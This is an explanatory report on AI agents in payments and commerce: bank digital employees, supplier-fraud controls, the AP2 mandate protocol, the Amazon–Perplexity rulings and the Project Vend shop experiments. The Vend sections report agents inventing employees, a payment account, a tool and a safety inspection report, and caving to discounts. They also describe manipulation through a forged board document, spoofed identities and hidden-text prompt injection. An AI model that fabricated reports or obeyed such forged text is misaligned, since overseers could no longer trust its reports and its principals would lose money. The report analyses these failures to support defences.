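The manager also needs time to review the agents' work. Lewis oversees nine digital employees in addition to thousands of people, as Picker and Shah report, so others must do most of the reviewing. An agent is available 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a full-time employee. An agent that took 30 seconds per payment and never paused could repair 2,880 payments a day. A reviewer who spent a minute on each could check 480 in an eight-hour shift, so the bank would need six shifts a day to keep up with one agent. The bank could spread the shifts across its offices in New York, London and Asia, or let the work wait until morning and lose some of the time the agent saved.

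Under this kind of pressure, a bank may sample the output or ask reviewers to work faster. BNY's managers have a live dashboard that shows how much each agent has processed, how long it took, which transactions it missed and how often reviewers approved the result. The payments team once noticed that reviewers were sending back correct work because they were used to the old process. The team addressed this with what Microsoft calls "coaching, recalibration, retraining".

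That was probably sensible, since needless rejections waste time. But a manager who sees the approval rate fall can't tell from the dashboard whether reviewers are being stubborn or have noticed a real problem. Someone has to check the rejected cases against the facts before telling reviewers to be less strict. Otherwise the bank may train them to approve more, and the approval rate would rise even if the agent had got worse.

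BNY is also developing a "Digital Employee Agency", a formal process for deciding when to use an agent instead of an employee or contractor. It includes scorecards and a structured process for retiring an agent when a better version is available. A scorecard works well for detecting frequent faults. For example, if the agent regularly misreads Polish addresses, the manager will see many rejected repairs from Poland.

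A rare and serious fault is much harder to catch. If the agent made a dangerous mistake in one payment out of 10,000, it would make about two a week at 2,880 payments a day, yet its accuracy would be 99.99 percent, which would look excellent in a performance review. A manager who read 200 random repairs would have about a 2 percent chance of finding such a mistake, and would need to read about 30,000 to have a 95 percent chance. Reviewing every payment helps only if the reviewers recognise the mistake, because otherwise the dashboard will count it as an approval. A bank would do better to write test cases for the mistakes it fears most, such as a town whose name also occurs in a sanctioned country, and run them again after every change.

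### When one agent handles the whole purchase

All companies pay suppliers, even though most don't repair other people's payments. In a company with ordinary controls, one employee orders the goods and another enters the supplier's bank details in the accounting system. A clerk in accounts payable, the department that handles incoming invoices, then compares the invoice with the order and the delivery note. Finally, someone in finance releases the payment through the bank's website.

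According to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026), the biggest risk from finance agents is their authority rather than their tendency to invent facts. An agent that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments can combine in one identity duties that companies have spent decades keeping separate, even if nobody decided that it should.

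Suppose a manager forwards an email from a new caterer and asks the agent to take care of it. The agent reads the caterer's offer in the mailbox and creates a supplier in the accounting system, copying the bank details from the email. It uses the offer to write a purchase order in the procurement system. When the invoice arrives, the agent matches it to the order and enters a payment request on the bank's website. Each action is useful, and a different department may have granted the access for each.

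The company's written policy requires different people to set up the supplier, match the invoice and request the payment, but one agent now does all three. The access list may still look correct, because the agent has a separate account in each system and no single account is allowed to both create and approve the same record.

Comparing the invoice with the order also loses most of its value. The comparison protects a company because the order normally comes from someone who wanted the goods, while the invoice comes from the supplier. If the agent wrote the order from the supplier's own email, the two will match even if nobody at the company wanted a caterer. A fraudster could then supply the facts for every later check with one convincing email.

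One remedy is to let agents prepare payments but not release them. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Make Cross-Border Payments Faster* (2026) takes this view of international payments, where preparing a payment can take considerably longer than moving the money. The company would keep most of the time savings, and a person would still make the final decision. But that person usually sees only what the agent has prepared, so the protection also depends on who supplied the information.

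### A supplier's new bank account

An invented example shows how much the arrangement matters. A furniture maker owes its packaging supplier $48,000, due on Friday. On Tuesday, a criminal who has broken into the supplier's email account uses it to send the furniture maker a forged letter announcing a new bank account. This fraud is much older than AI agents, and human clerks fall for it too.

**With one agent identity**, the agent reads the email, replaces the account number in the supplier's record and prepares Friday's payment. The invoice matches the order and the delivery note because the furniture maker did buy the boxes. The employee who releases the payment sees a familiar supplier, the expected amount and a successful match, and approves it. The criminal receives $48,000. The email contains no hidden instruction, so a filter against prompt injection may not flag it. Updating suppliers'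 details is part of the agent's job, and here it acted on a fraudulent email.

When agents have separate identities, one reads the mail and can propose a new account number but can't change the supplier's record. Another matches invoices and has no access to email. A third prepares payments and can use only account numbers the company has confirmed. The accounting system marks the new number as unconfirmed and blocks payments to it.

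Separate identities prevent any agent from skipping the next check, so the company can put a useful one there. The separation doesn't expose the fraud by itself. If a fourth agent confirmed the change after reading the first agent's summary, it would rely on the same forged letter and might well approve the change.

The next check in this example is a **call-back**, in which an employee phones the supplier and asks whether it has changed banks. The employee must take the phone number from the original contract or another record that the mail agent can't edit, because the number in the letter may belong to the criminal. The supplier says its account hasn't changed, so the company doesn't send the criminal any money.

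The call-back needn't take much time. If a company has 2,000 suppliers and 5 percent of them change banks each year, it has to make 100 calls a year. At 15 minutes each, that is 25 hours. Asking an employee to approve every invoice would take far longer and wouldn't catch this fraud, since nothing is wrong with the invoice.

An employee in a hurry may still tick the box without making the call. The company can prepare for this with a **release limit**. For example, the bank's software could pay no more than $5,000 in total to any account added in the past ten days. The real supplier would probably ask about its missing money before the criminal received the rest. The limit has to cover the total and not just each payment, and the agent must not be able to change it.

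These controls also inconvenience honest suppliers. A supplier that has really changed banks must take a phone call and may wait ten days for most of its money. A company could shorten the wait for suppliers it knows well, but it would risk a larger loss.

### Whether agents are easier to audit than staff

Defenders of bank agents think banks limit what the agents can access. In American Banker's *Digital workers are coming. Managing them is a new challenge*, Chabria, an adviser to banks, says he has not seen a bank let its agents do whatever they want. The ones he knows have a job scope, defined inputs and outputs, and guardrails. Forrester reports that Michael Demissie, BNY's head of applied AI, says every action of a digital employee is "fully auditable" and "the rationale is logged".

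The defenders have a good case for a task like address repair. A clerk who corrects 100 addresses a day will rarely write down why she chose one York over another, and after six months she won't remember. The agent's log can contain the original address, the query to the mapping service, the answer and the change. If the mapping service had a wrong entry for York, the bank can later find every payment that relied on it. It could hardly do this for corrections clerks made from memory or after a phone call.

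An auditor can rely more on the logged query and answer, which ordinary software recorded, than on the logged rationale, because a model may give a fluent reason that played no part in the action. Logs also don't prevent losses. In the furniture maker's case, a perfect log would show when the agent changed the account number, but the criminal would probably have moved the money before anybody read it.

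The defenders' argument also depends on the agent staying narrow. Microsoft likewise says that tight scope made BNY's first payment agent trustworthy and auditable. An auditor can quickly learn what a correct address repair looks like. If the agent has two dozen skills across several systems, the auditor also has to work out which combinations are dangerous. The ability to edit a supplier's record may be harmless until the same digital employee can also prepare payments, so a bank should recheck the whole set of skills each time it adds one.

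## Agents that place and pay for orders

When an agent buys something, the shop, the card network and the bank that issued the card have a few seconds to decide whether somebody really authorised the purchase. They can't look up the agent's login and suspend it, as a bank's staff can with an agent that repairs stuck payments inside the bank. Google, Visa, Mastercard, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have all published schemes that give shops, card networks and banks a way to check the authorisation.

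### Why agents have trouble at an ordinary checkout

When a person pays by card online, the shop sends the card details through a payment processor and a card network to the issuer, the bank that provided the card. The issuer can't see the buyer, so it looks for signs that the buyer is the cardholder, such as a familiar phone or a plausible purchase, and asks for a code or a fingerprint if it has doubts. Shops also try to keep automated visitors out, because criminals use bots to test stolen card numbers. An agent that runs in a data centre and fills in the payment form within two seconds looks more like one of these bots than a customer.

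Payment systems handle orders and charges from programs every day, but only from familiar ones. A streaming service charges the same card every month, and a manufacturer's purchasing software may send orders over a connection that the manufacturer set up with the supplier in advance. An AI agent, however, may choose a shop that its owner has never heard of.

Giving the agent an employee's card number and passwords is an easy workaround, but the card number works at almost any shop, and the payment contains no record of what the employee asked for. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the bank and the shop then can't tell whether the user authorized that particular purchase, whether the request reflects what the user wanted, or who is accountable if something goes wrong.

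### How Google's protocol authorises a purchase

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It is based on mandates, which are signed, machine-readable statements of what an agent may buy, from whom and for how much. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed a mandate and whether it has changed since.

The first version of AP2 had separate mandates for the buyer's intent, the cart and the payment, as PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reported at the launch. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys, and the agent shows it to the seller. The Payment Mandate covers the payment, and the agent shows it to the credential provider (the bank or digital wallet that supplies the payment details). The card network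 and the seller's payment processor may also check the Payment Mandate.

Either mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate contains conditions, while a closed one refers to a particular cart. A buyer who is present checks the final cart and signs the closed mandates. A buyer who will be absent signs open mandates in advance, which include the agent's public key, and the agent later signs the closed mandates with its own key. For example, AP2's documentation describes a buyer who wants two concert tickets near the main stage, as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. Google added purchases by absent buyers in April 2026, according to *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026).

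| Document | Who signs it | Who checks it | What the check can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | The seller | Anyone who later examines the purchase | The seller offered these items at this price |
| Open mandates | The buyer, or an agent provider on a trust list | The seller and the credential provider, each for its own mandate | What the buyer allowed, until when, and which agent may act |
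| Closed Checkout Mandate | The buyer if present, otherwise the agent | The seller | The cart is the one the seller offered, and it meets the conditions |
| Closed Payment Mandate | The buyer if present, otherwise the agent | The credential provider, the processor and sometimes the network | The payment belongs to this cart and meets the conditions |

The closed mandates contain a hash of the cart, a short code calculated from the cart's contents. If anyone changes a single digit of the price, the code no longer matches.

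The specification treats the agent as "a potential attacker". The buyer therefore signs on a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary code controls without a language model, so the agent can't show the buyer one thing and submit another. Ordinary code must also do all the checking, even at a shop that uses its own agent to talk to customers.

Two provisions weaken the scheme. Sellers may accept a mandate signed by an agent provider on a trust list instead of by the buyer, and they then rely on the provider to have asked the buyer. AP2 also allows one company to play several or all of the roles. The firm that sells the shopping agent could also run the trusted surface and supply the payment details, which brings back the problem of one party preparing and approving the same payment.

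### A $500 order for office supplies

Suppose an architecture firm lets its purchasing agent spend up to $500 on office supplies from three approved sellers. On Monday the office manager signs open mandates that name the sellers, set the limit and expire on Friday. On Wednesday the agent fills a cart with $430 of paper and toner from one of the sellers. The seller signs the cart, and the agent signs the closed mandates. The credential provider checks the seller and the amount, then releases payment details for this cart. The seller checks that the cart is the one it offered and meets the manager's conditions, then charges the firm.

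| What goes wrong | Does the mandate stop it? |
|---|---|
| The agent picks a fourth seller | Yes, because the seller isn't on the list |
| The cart comes to $560 | Yes, because it exceeds the limit |
| Somebody alters the cart after the agent has signed | Yes, because the hash no longer matches |
| The agent pays $480 for luxury notepads | No, if they count as office supplies |
| The agent misreads "ten boxes of paper" as ten single packs | Only if the manager notices before she signs |
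| The agent places many small orders | Partly, depending on how many mandates it can get |

Suppose an agent misreads a manager's request as an order for ten packs of paper. The agent drafts the mandate from its understanding of the request, and AP2's documentation requires it to repeat that understanding back to her for approval. If the draft mentions ten packs, she can correct it. If it mentions only "paper, up to $500", she will sign it, and the error will appear later in a cart that meets every condition in the mandate. A seller that doubts whether it can meet a vague request may ask the buyer to confirm, but it has little reason to doubt an order for ten packs of paper.

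A restriction to "office supplies" is also harder to enforce than a dollar limit. AP2 requires each type of condition to come with an exact procedure for evaluating it. Code can compare product numbers with a list, but it can't easily tell whether a $300 coffee machine is an office supply. Only the seller checks the items before the sale, and it earns money from the order. The credential provider receives the hash of the cart but not necessarily its contents. The firm should therefore put its most important limits, on amount and seller, in the Payment Mandate, where a party other than the seller will check them.

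Under AP2, an agent may present an open mandate again only if a recipient has rejected the previous attempt, so one mandate should lead to one purchase. But this rule depends on compliance by the agent, which the specification treats as untrusted. A seller can't tell from its own order whether the agent has already used the same mandate at another shop. The credential provider is in a better position to detect this, since the agent needs it for every payment. Even if no mandate is reused, a manager who signs a new $500 mandate whenever the agent asks will have let it spend $10,000 after 20 mandates. To prevent this, the firm needs somebody other than the agent to keep a monthly total.

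Mandates also limit the damage from prompt injection. A product page might contain hidden text that directs agents to the most expensive toner. The signature check won't detect this, but the firm can lose at most $500 on that mandate, and the money goes to a seller it knows and can ask for a refund. If the agent had the employee's card number instead, the same hidden text could have led it to spend the whole credit limit at a shop in another country.

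### Other schemes, and what is in use

The competing schemes overlap but focus on different parts of the problem. In Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, agents sign their requests to a shop's website so that the shop can tell approved agents from hostile bots. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token tied to a particular agent. Mastercard and Google also developed Verifiable Intent, which records what the user authorised. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol handles checkout at participating sellers, using a payment token limited to one seller and a maximum amount.

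Programs can also pay each other in stablecoins, digital tokens whose value follows that of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. With x402, a payment method from the crypto company Coinbase, a program requests data, the server replies with a price, and the program pays and repeats the request. This suits purchases worth a fraction of a cent, for which card fees would be too high. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) explains why such experiments are easier outside regulated finance. A program can control a crypto wallet directly, but it can't become a bank's counterparty until someone has opened an account, passed the client checks and settled who is liable. Gong doesn't conclude that the crypto route is safer. Blockchain transfers are generally irreversible, and there is no card issuer to handle complaints.

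Common standards for agent payments are still being developed. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body best known for passkeys, began work on them, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the payments group. The group will evaluate and develop both AP2 and Verifiable Intent further, according to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, so AP2 is not yet a finished industry standard.

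There is little public evidence of live use. Mastercard completed agent-led business purchases in Australia and New Zealand in April 2026, according to *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance*, an article on the marketing site DesignRush. More than 60 firms, including American Express and PayPal, supported Google's AP2 at launch, but that doesn't show how many payments go through it. Some shopping agents already in use, including Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Muse, use a shop's ordinary website without the shop having to join a scheme, and at least one shop has objected.

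### Whether a shop may refuse a customer's agent

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop in the user's Amazon account. In a letter dated October 31, 2025, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and ordered it to keep its agents out of the store (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon wanted Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as an ordinary Chrome browser. According to Search Engine Journal, Perplexity answered that an agent has the same permissions as the user it works for.

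Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Each side had a commercial interest in the outcome. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity argued that Amazon was suppressing a rival product that weakened Amazon's advertising and upselling. Amazon cited a worse shopping experience and risks to customer data.

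On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily banned Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the Amazon data they had collected. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier case about a company that kept using Facebook with users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. On this reading, Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the ban within days and threw it out on August 4.

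The appeals court's reasoning depends on how Comet communicates. The browser runs on the customer's computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next, and the customer's computer then contacts Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The CFAA penalises whoever accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges concluded that it is the customer who accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

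McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision and points to another of the judges' concerns. Because the CFAA is also a criminal statute, Amazon's theory might have made criminals of ordinary customers who used an agent. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and thought a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, notes that they didn't settle whether the assistant is more like a browser that fills in an address, as Perplexity argued, or more like a human shopper.

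On September 10 the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues because the ruling concerned only the temporary ban and the two hacking laws. The judges left open claims under contract and tort law, and confirmed that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon has since done so. In September it began blocking Muse, and users who sent the agent to the store saw a notice that unauthorised agents violate the conditions those users had accepted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. At launch, Meta had denied that the agent could see anyone's password. On September 21 Amazon also filed an amended complaint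 against Perplexity. In it, Amazon relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The August ruling depends heavily on Comet's technical set-up, so a correction to the facts could change the result.

A shop in the western states can therefore still refuse an agent by blocking it or enforcing the shop's terms, but it can't count on the hacking laws to stop the agent's maker. The ruling may protect a typical company agent less than it protects Comet. The architecture firm's agent probably runs in a data centre and contacts the seller's website without going through an employee's browser. Cooley expects such agents to carry greater legal risk.

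The ruling also matters for the customer, because if the customer is the one who accesses the site, a shop may have a claim against them for sending a forbidden agent. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, raises this possibility and doubts there is an easy answer. Shops need to keep out hostile programs, but people can't research the terms of every website before they visit it. A company can check the terms of three approved sellers, and it should, since losing its account with one of them could cost more than the agent saves.

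Shops that block agents also create an incentive not to identify them, because agents that identify themselves are the easiest to block. This conflicts with Visa's scheme and AP2, which work best if agents identify themselves.

### Who is bound by the order, and who bears the loss

A company can't get out of an order just because no employee looked at it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if nobody knew what they did or what the terms were. The federal E-SIGN Act likewise protects contracts made by "electronic agents", as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the company. A company that set up the agent and gave it an account with the seller would usually find that attribution hard to deny.

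Ordinary contract law offers some relief for obvious mistakes. If the architecture firm has 12 employees and its agent orders 4,000 toner cartridges, a court may let the firm cancel because the seller had reason to know something was wrong. The firm has no such argument for the luxury notepads and has to rely on the seller's returns policy.

Under payment law, a customer's right to get money back from the bank depends mostly on whether they authorised the payment, not on whether it was sensible.

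Regulation E covers electronic payments from **consumer bank accounts** in the United States, including debit card payments. A consumer whose card is stolen usually loses no more than $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of finding out. After that the limit rises to $500, and she can lose more if she doesn't report fraudulent payments on her statement within 60 days. These limits don't apply if she gave her card or login to the person who made the payments. The official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what she allowed. She is fully liable for that person's payments until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make them.

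The drafters of this rule had people in mind, not AI agents. A bank could argue that the consumer gave access to the company that runs the agent, or that the agent is her tool and its payments are her own. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning resembles the second argument, but the judges confined it to computer access. Under either argument, the consumer would pay for the agent's mistakes. The law is less settled when a criminal uses hidden text to take over the agent, because she could reply that the criminal initiated the payment without her authority.

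**Business accounts** get no protection from Regulation E. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have enacted, governs most bank transfers that a company orders. The bank and the company usually agree on a security procedure, such as a login with a one-time code or a digital signature. If the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith, the company generally bears the loss from an order that passed it, even if nobody at the company authorised the order.

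Suppose an intruder copies the agent's key from the firm's server and transfers $40,000. The signature is valid, so the bank pays. The firm could shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the intruder didn't get in through its staff or a source it controlled, but the key came from its own server. Agreeing on a limit with the bank beforehand would protect the firm better. Article 4A holds the bank to restrictions it has agreed to in writing, so if the bank had agreed to pay no more than $500 on the agent's signature, it couldn't charge the firm for the $40,000. A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions does not bind the bank.

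A small firm will probably buy its toner with a company credit card, and Article 4A doesn't apply to credit card payments. Federal law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, even on business cards, but a company with cards for ten or more employees can agree with the issuer to give up the cap. The cap also doesn't cover charges by a user the cardholder authorised, and it would be hard to describe an agent as unauthorised if the firm gave it the card.

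The European Union's second Payment Services Directive also bases authorisation on the payer's consent but protects the payer more. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and a consumer bears at most €50 of the loss unless she acted fraudulently, deliberately broke the security rules or was grossly negligent. The bank's record that somebody used the right credentials is not necessarily enough to prove that the payer consented. Businesses can agree to give up several of these protections, including the rule on proof.

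EU rules also make it harder for an agent to buy while its owner is away. For most online payments, the payer must confirm with a code tied to the exact amount and payee. The office manager can't do this on Monday for a cart the agent fills on Wednesday. The rules exempt some dedicated corporate payment systems if the national regulator is satisfied that they are equally secure. A seller can also collect the money itself under an authorisation the buyer gave earlier. If that authorisation left the amount open, a consumer has eight weeks to claim back a charge that was higher than she could reasonably have expected. This refund right is well suited to purchases made under a vague mandate, but businesses can waive it too.

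### What a signed mandate is worth in a dispute

The schemes' supporters argue, with good reason, that they would provide better evidence in disputes. Today, a shop that receives a complaint about an agent's purchase can show little more than a card number and a delivery address. Under AP2 it could produce the cart, the conditions that the buyer signed and the receipts, all of which anyone can check for changes. The signed cart also protects an honest buyer, because a seller that delivers different toner can't claim that the firm ordered it.

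A signed mandate also makes it harder for the buyer to deny having authorised a purchase. If an agent spends $480 on luxury notepads, a firm that signed no mandate can at least argue about what it had allowed the agent to do, but if it signed one for up to $500, the seller can show that it allowed that amount. As the evidence improves, whoever signed will bear more of the losses from the agent's poor choices, unless the agent's vendor has agreed to cover them.

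Google's protocol also doesn't specify who pays. Its documentation lists accountability among the problems that agents create, but the protocol is meant only to provide supporting evidence to help payment networks work out their own liability rules. The specification's scope excludes how disputes are handled, how long anyone must keep the records and how others can retrieve them. It is safer for the firm to save its own copy of the Checkout Mandate. Otherwise, the shopping agent and the seller may be the only ones able to supply it, and in a dispute with the seller the firm may depend on its agent's vendor for a copy.

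Signatures work best against criminals who alter an order or use a mandate issued to another agent. They are much less useful against a dishonest shop, which can sign a valid cart and never deliver. A list of approved sellers protects the architecture firm from this, but a consumer who asks an agent to find the cheapest shoes on the web has no such list. Gong notes that an agent may also rely on a model, a data provider and other agents that all belong to different companies. If a data provider's wrong price leads to a bad purchase, every signature can be valid, and the firm still has to find out which company made the mistake and whether its contract lets it recover the money.

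## An agent put in charge of a shop

The architecture firm's purchasing agent has one task, a spending limit and three approved sellers. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic gave an agent the much broader job of running a small shop in its San Francisco office at a profit. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the shop lost money instead, in more detail than companies usually publish about their own agents.

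Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 for about a month. It was instructed to make a profit by selling popular products bought from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, change prices at the checkout, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging system. It could also email wholesalers and Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. No emails reached anyone outside the experiment, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

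The notes were important because a month of messages and orders doesn't fit in a language model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. The agent therefore had little information about the previous week beyond what it had written down and then looked up.

### How the shop lost money

Claudius did some of the job well. When an employee asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. It started a pre-order service after a customer suggested one, and it refused requests for dangerous goods.

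The agent was much worse with money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15 a six-pack, and the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and did not change the price when a customer pointed this out. For a while it told customers to send their payments to a Venmo account it had made up.

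An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, and others then wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of cubes that it was going to sell for less than it had paid.

Customers also persuaded the agent to offer discount codes and lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25 percent off when they were 99 percent of its customers. The agent called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

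Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree. Agreeing does no harm when somebody asks a chatbot for a shorter summary, but giving a customer a discount loses the shop money, and the shop's owner isn't in the conversation to object.

This also helps explain why the losses built up slowly. Suppose a snack costs the shop $2 and sells for $3. A 25 percent discount lowers the price to $2.25, which still leaves a small profit. A second 25 percent discount lowers it to $1.69, and the shop loses money. Each discount looks like a modest favour in its own conversation. To notice the loss, the agent has to compare the final price with a cost it may have recorded days earlier, or not at all.

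Better records might not have prevented the strangest episode. On March 31, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When an employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service, and later wrote that it had signed its contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it sent a series of emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after recording an invented meeting in which security had explained its behavior as the result of an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or why it ended.

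### What changed in the second phase

A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers the following months, when the company replaced the model twice and rebuilt most of the setup around it.

| Change | Problem it addressed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5 | Poor judgement in general | Better at finding goods and setting prices, but still easy to fool |
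| An inventory system that always shows what each item cost | Sales below cost | Part of the improvement in margins |
| Records of customers, orders and deliveries | Forgotten details | Helped the agent keep track over weeks |
| Links that collect payment before the agent orders | Customers who never pay | Lower risk on special orders |
| A required check of price and delivery time before each quote | Low prices and optimistic promises | Higher prices and longer waits, both more realistic |
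| A second agent that makes custom clothing and gifts | One agent doing everything | A decent profit on many of its products |
| A third agent as chief executive | Discounts and gifts | Fewer of both, but more refunds and store credits |

Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic counts the required check among the most effective changes and concludes that "bureaucracy matters". A checklist lets an agent with no memory of its own apply the lesson of the tungsten cubes to an order placed months later.

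The experiment can't show how much each change contributed to the improvement. Anthropic adjusted the system throughout, often several parts at a time, and never ran the old and new versions side by side under the same conditions. Many employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts after months of doing so, so some of the improvement may have come from less demanding customers.

Anthropic also kept one safeguard that didn't depend on any model. The agents had no access to a payment interface, so a person had to make every purchase. On Hsu and colleagues' scale, the shop ran at T2 for purchases and closer to T4 for prices and discounts.

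### An AI supervisor with the same weakness

The chief executive, named Seymour Cash, set sales targets and received reports from Claudius in a separate Slack channel. It announced that every financial decision needed its approval and that nothing should sell at a margin below 50 percent.

Discounts then fell by about 80 percent and free items by half, but Seymour also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the whole price instead of part of it. A company that tracked only discounts and free items would have missed these losses and judged the supervisor a success. Seymour approved about eight in nine of Claudius's requests to go easy on a customer, and rejected more than a hundred. Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money despite having Seymour as chief executive.

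The two agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic says they shared many blind spots. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius saw no problem, and Seymour praised the idea as innovative and drafted terms for 400 pounds. Neither agent noticed that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures, and the plan stopped only because another employee knew about the law.

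A bank has the same difficulty when a second copy of its onboarding agent checks the first. Seymour also learned about most customers from Claudius, so it had little independent information on which to base a disagreement. On some nights the two agents exchanged increasingly ecstatic messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Firmer instructions eventually stopped this.

Seymour refused some bad requests, so a supervising agent has some value. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes two agents running daily operations under a third as chief executive. In months of operation, no agent tried to get around the chief executive's decisions, but those decisions were poor. Ordinary code could easily enforce a 50 percent minimum margin by comparing the price with the recorded cost and rejecting anything too low. Seymour stated the minimum in a message instead, so a customer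 with a sympathetic story could override it.

### Customers who set out to cheat the shop

In late 2025 Anthropic let reporters at The Wall Street Journal test both versions of the system in their newsroom. The reporters persuaded the agent to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock (PYMNTS, *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons*, 2026).

The version with a chief executive also failed. The agents received an official-looking document, evidently written with AI, saying that the company's board had suspended Seymour's power to approve transactions and halted all sales for profit. Claudius passed it on to Seymour. After the two discussed it, Seymour accepted the board's supposed decision, and everything became free again. The trick resembles the forged letter about a supplier's new bank account. Seymour's authority rested on text, so another document could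 remove it, and neither agent had a way to ask a real board.

Anthropic's own staff had found the same weakness. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed it. After a few more messages, Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive, and the people running the project had to take back control.

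By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of several AI and technology companies, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales. The machines ran on six different language models, and none made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in.

An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 offered $50 of store credit for $1 during a "happy hour". A customer asked for a thousand of these, or $50,000 of credit for $1,000. The agent agreed, and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. Andon Labs puts the loss at $49,000. During the same promotion, the agent promised another customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It didn't add up what it had promised until someone asked whether the happy hour was financially viable. It then calculated that it had promised goods worth about $493,000 against $40 of revenue, asked Andon Labs for guidance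 and cancelled the orders.

The agents could see only the names of Slack users, so some customers created a profile identical to that of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person had to make the final purchase. Human review also stopped an email in which an agent tried to license algorithms from MIT for a customer who pretended to have a million dollars.

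Some agents invented things to satisfy the person asking. An agent on GPT-5 described a tool it didn't have for filling Amazon shopping carts, and gave the tool's technical name and a list of inputs when an employee pressed it. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, invented four employees who supposedly reviewed every price. When asked for the latest monthly safety inspection report, it produced a summary with a date and findings, and a link to a file that didn't exist.

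A company should worry more about that last case than about the Cybertruck. Auditors rely on inspection reports and approval records as evidence that somebody did the work, and a plausible report may go unchecked for years because it doesn't stand out the way a ridiculous price does. Andon Labs also used other models to monitor the agents, but these read only short windows of messages and often couldn't tell whether a statement was true, so the company added a periodic review of longer histories. A monitor with access to the file store could have checked whether the report existed.

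### Agents told to maximise profit

The office shops lost money because the agents gave in to customers. In Andon Labs' simulations, newer models have had the opposite problem.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version of the test, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. Suppliers may cheat, deliveries can be late and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs. In a variant called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines and can email each other. The standard instructions tell the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance.

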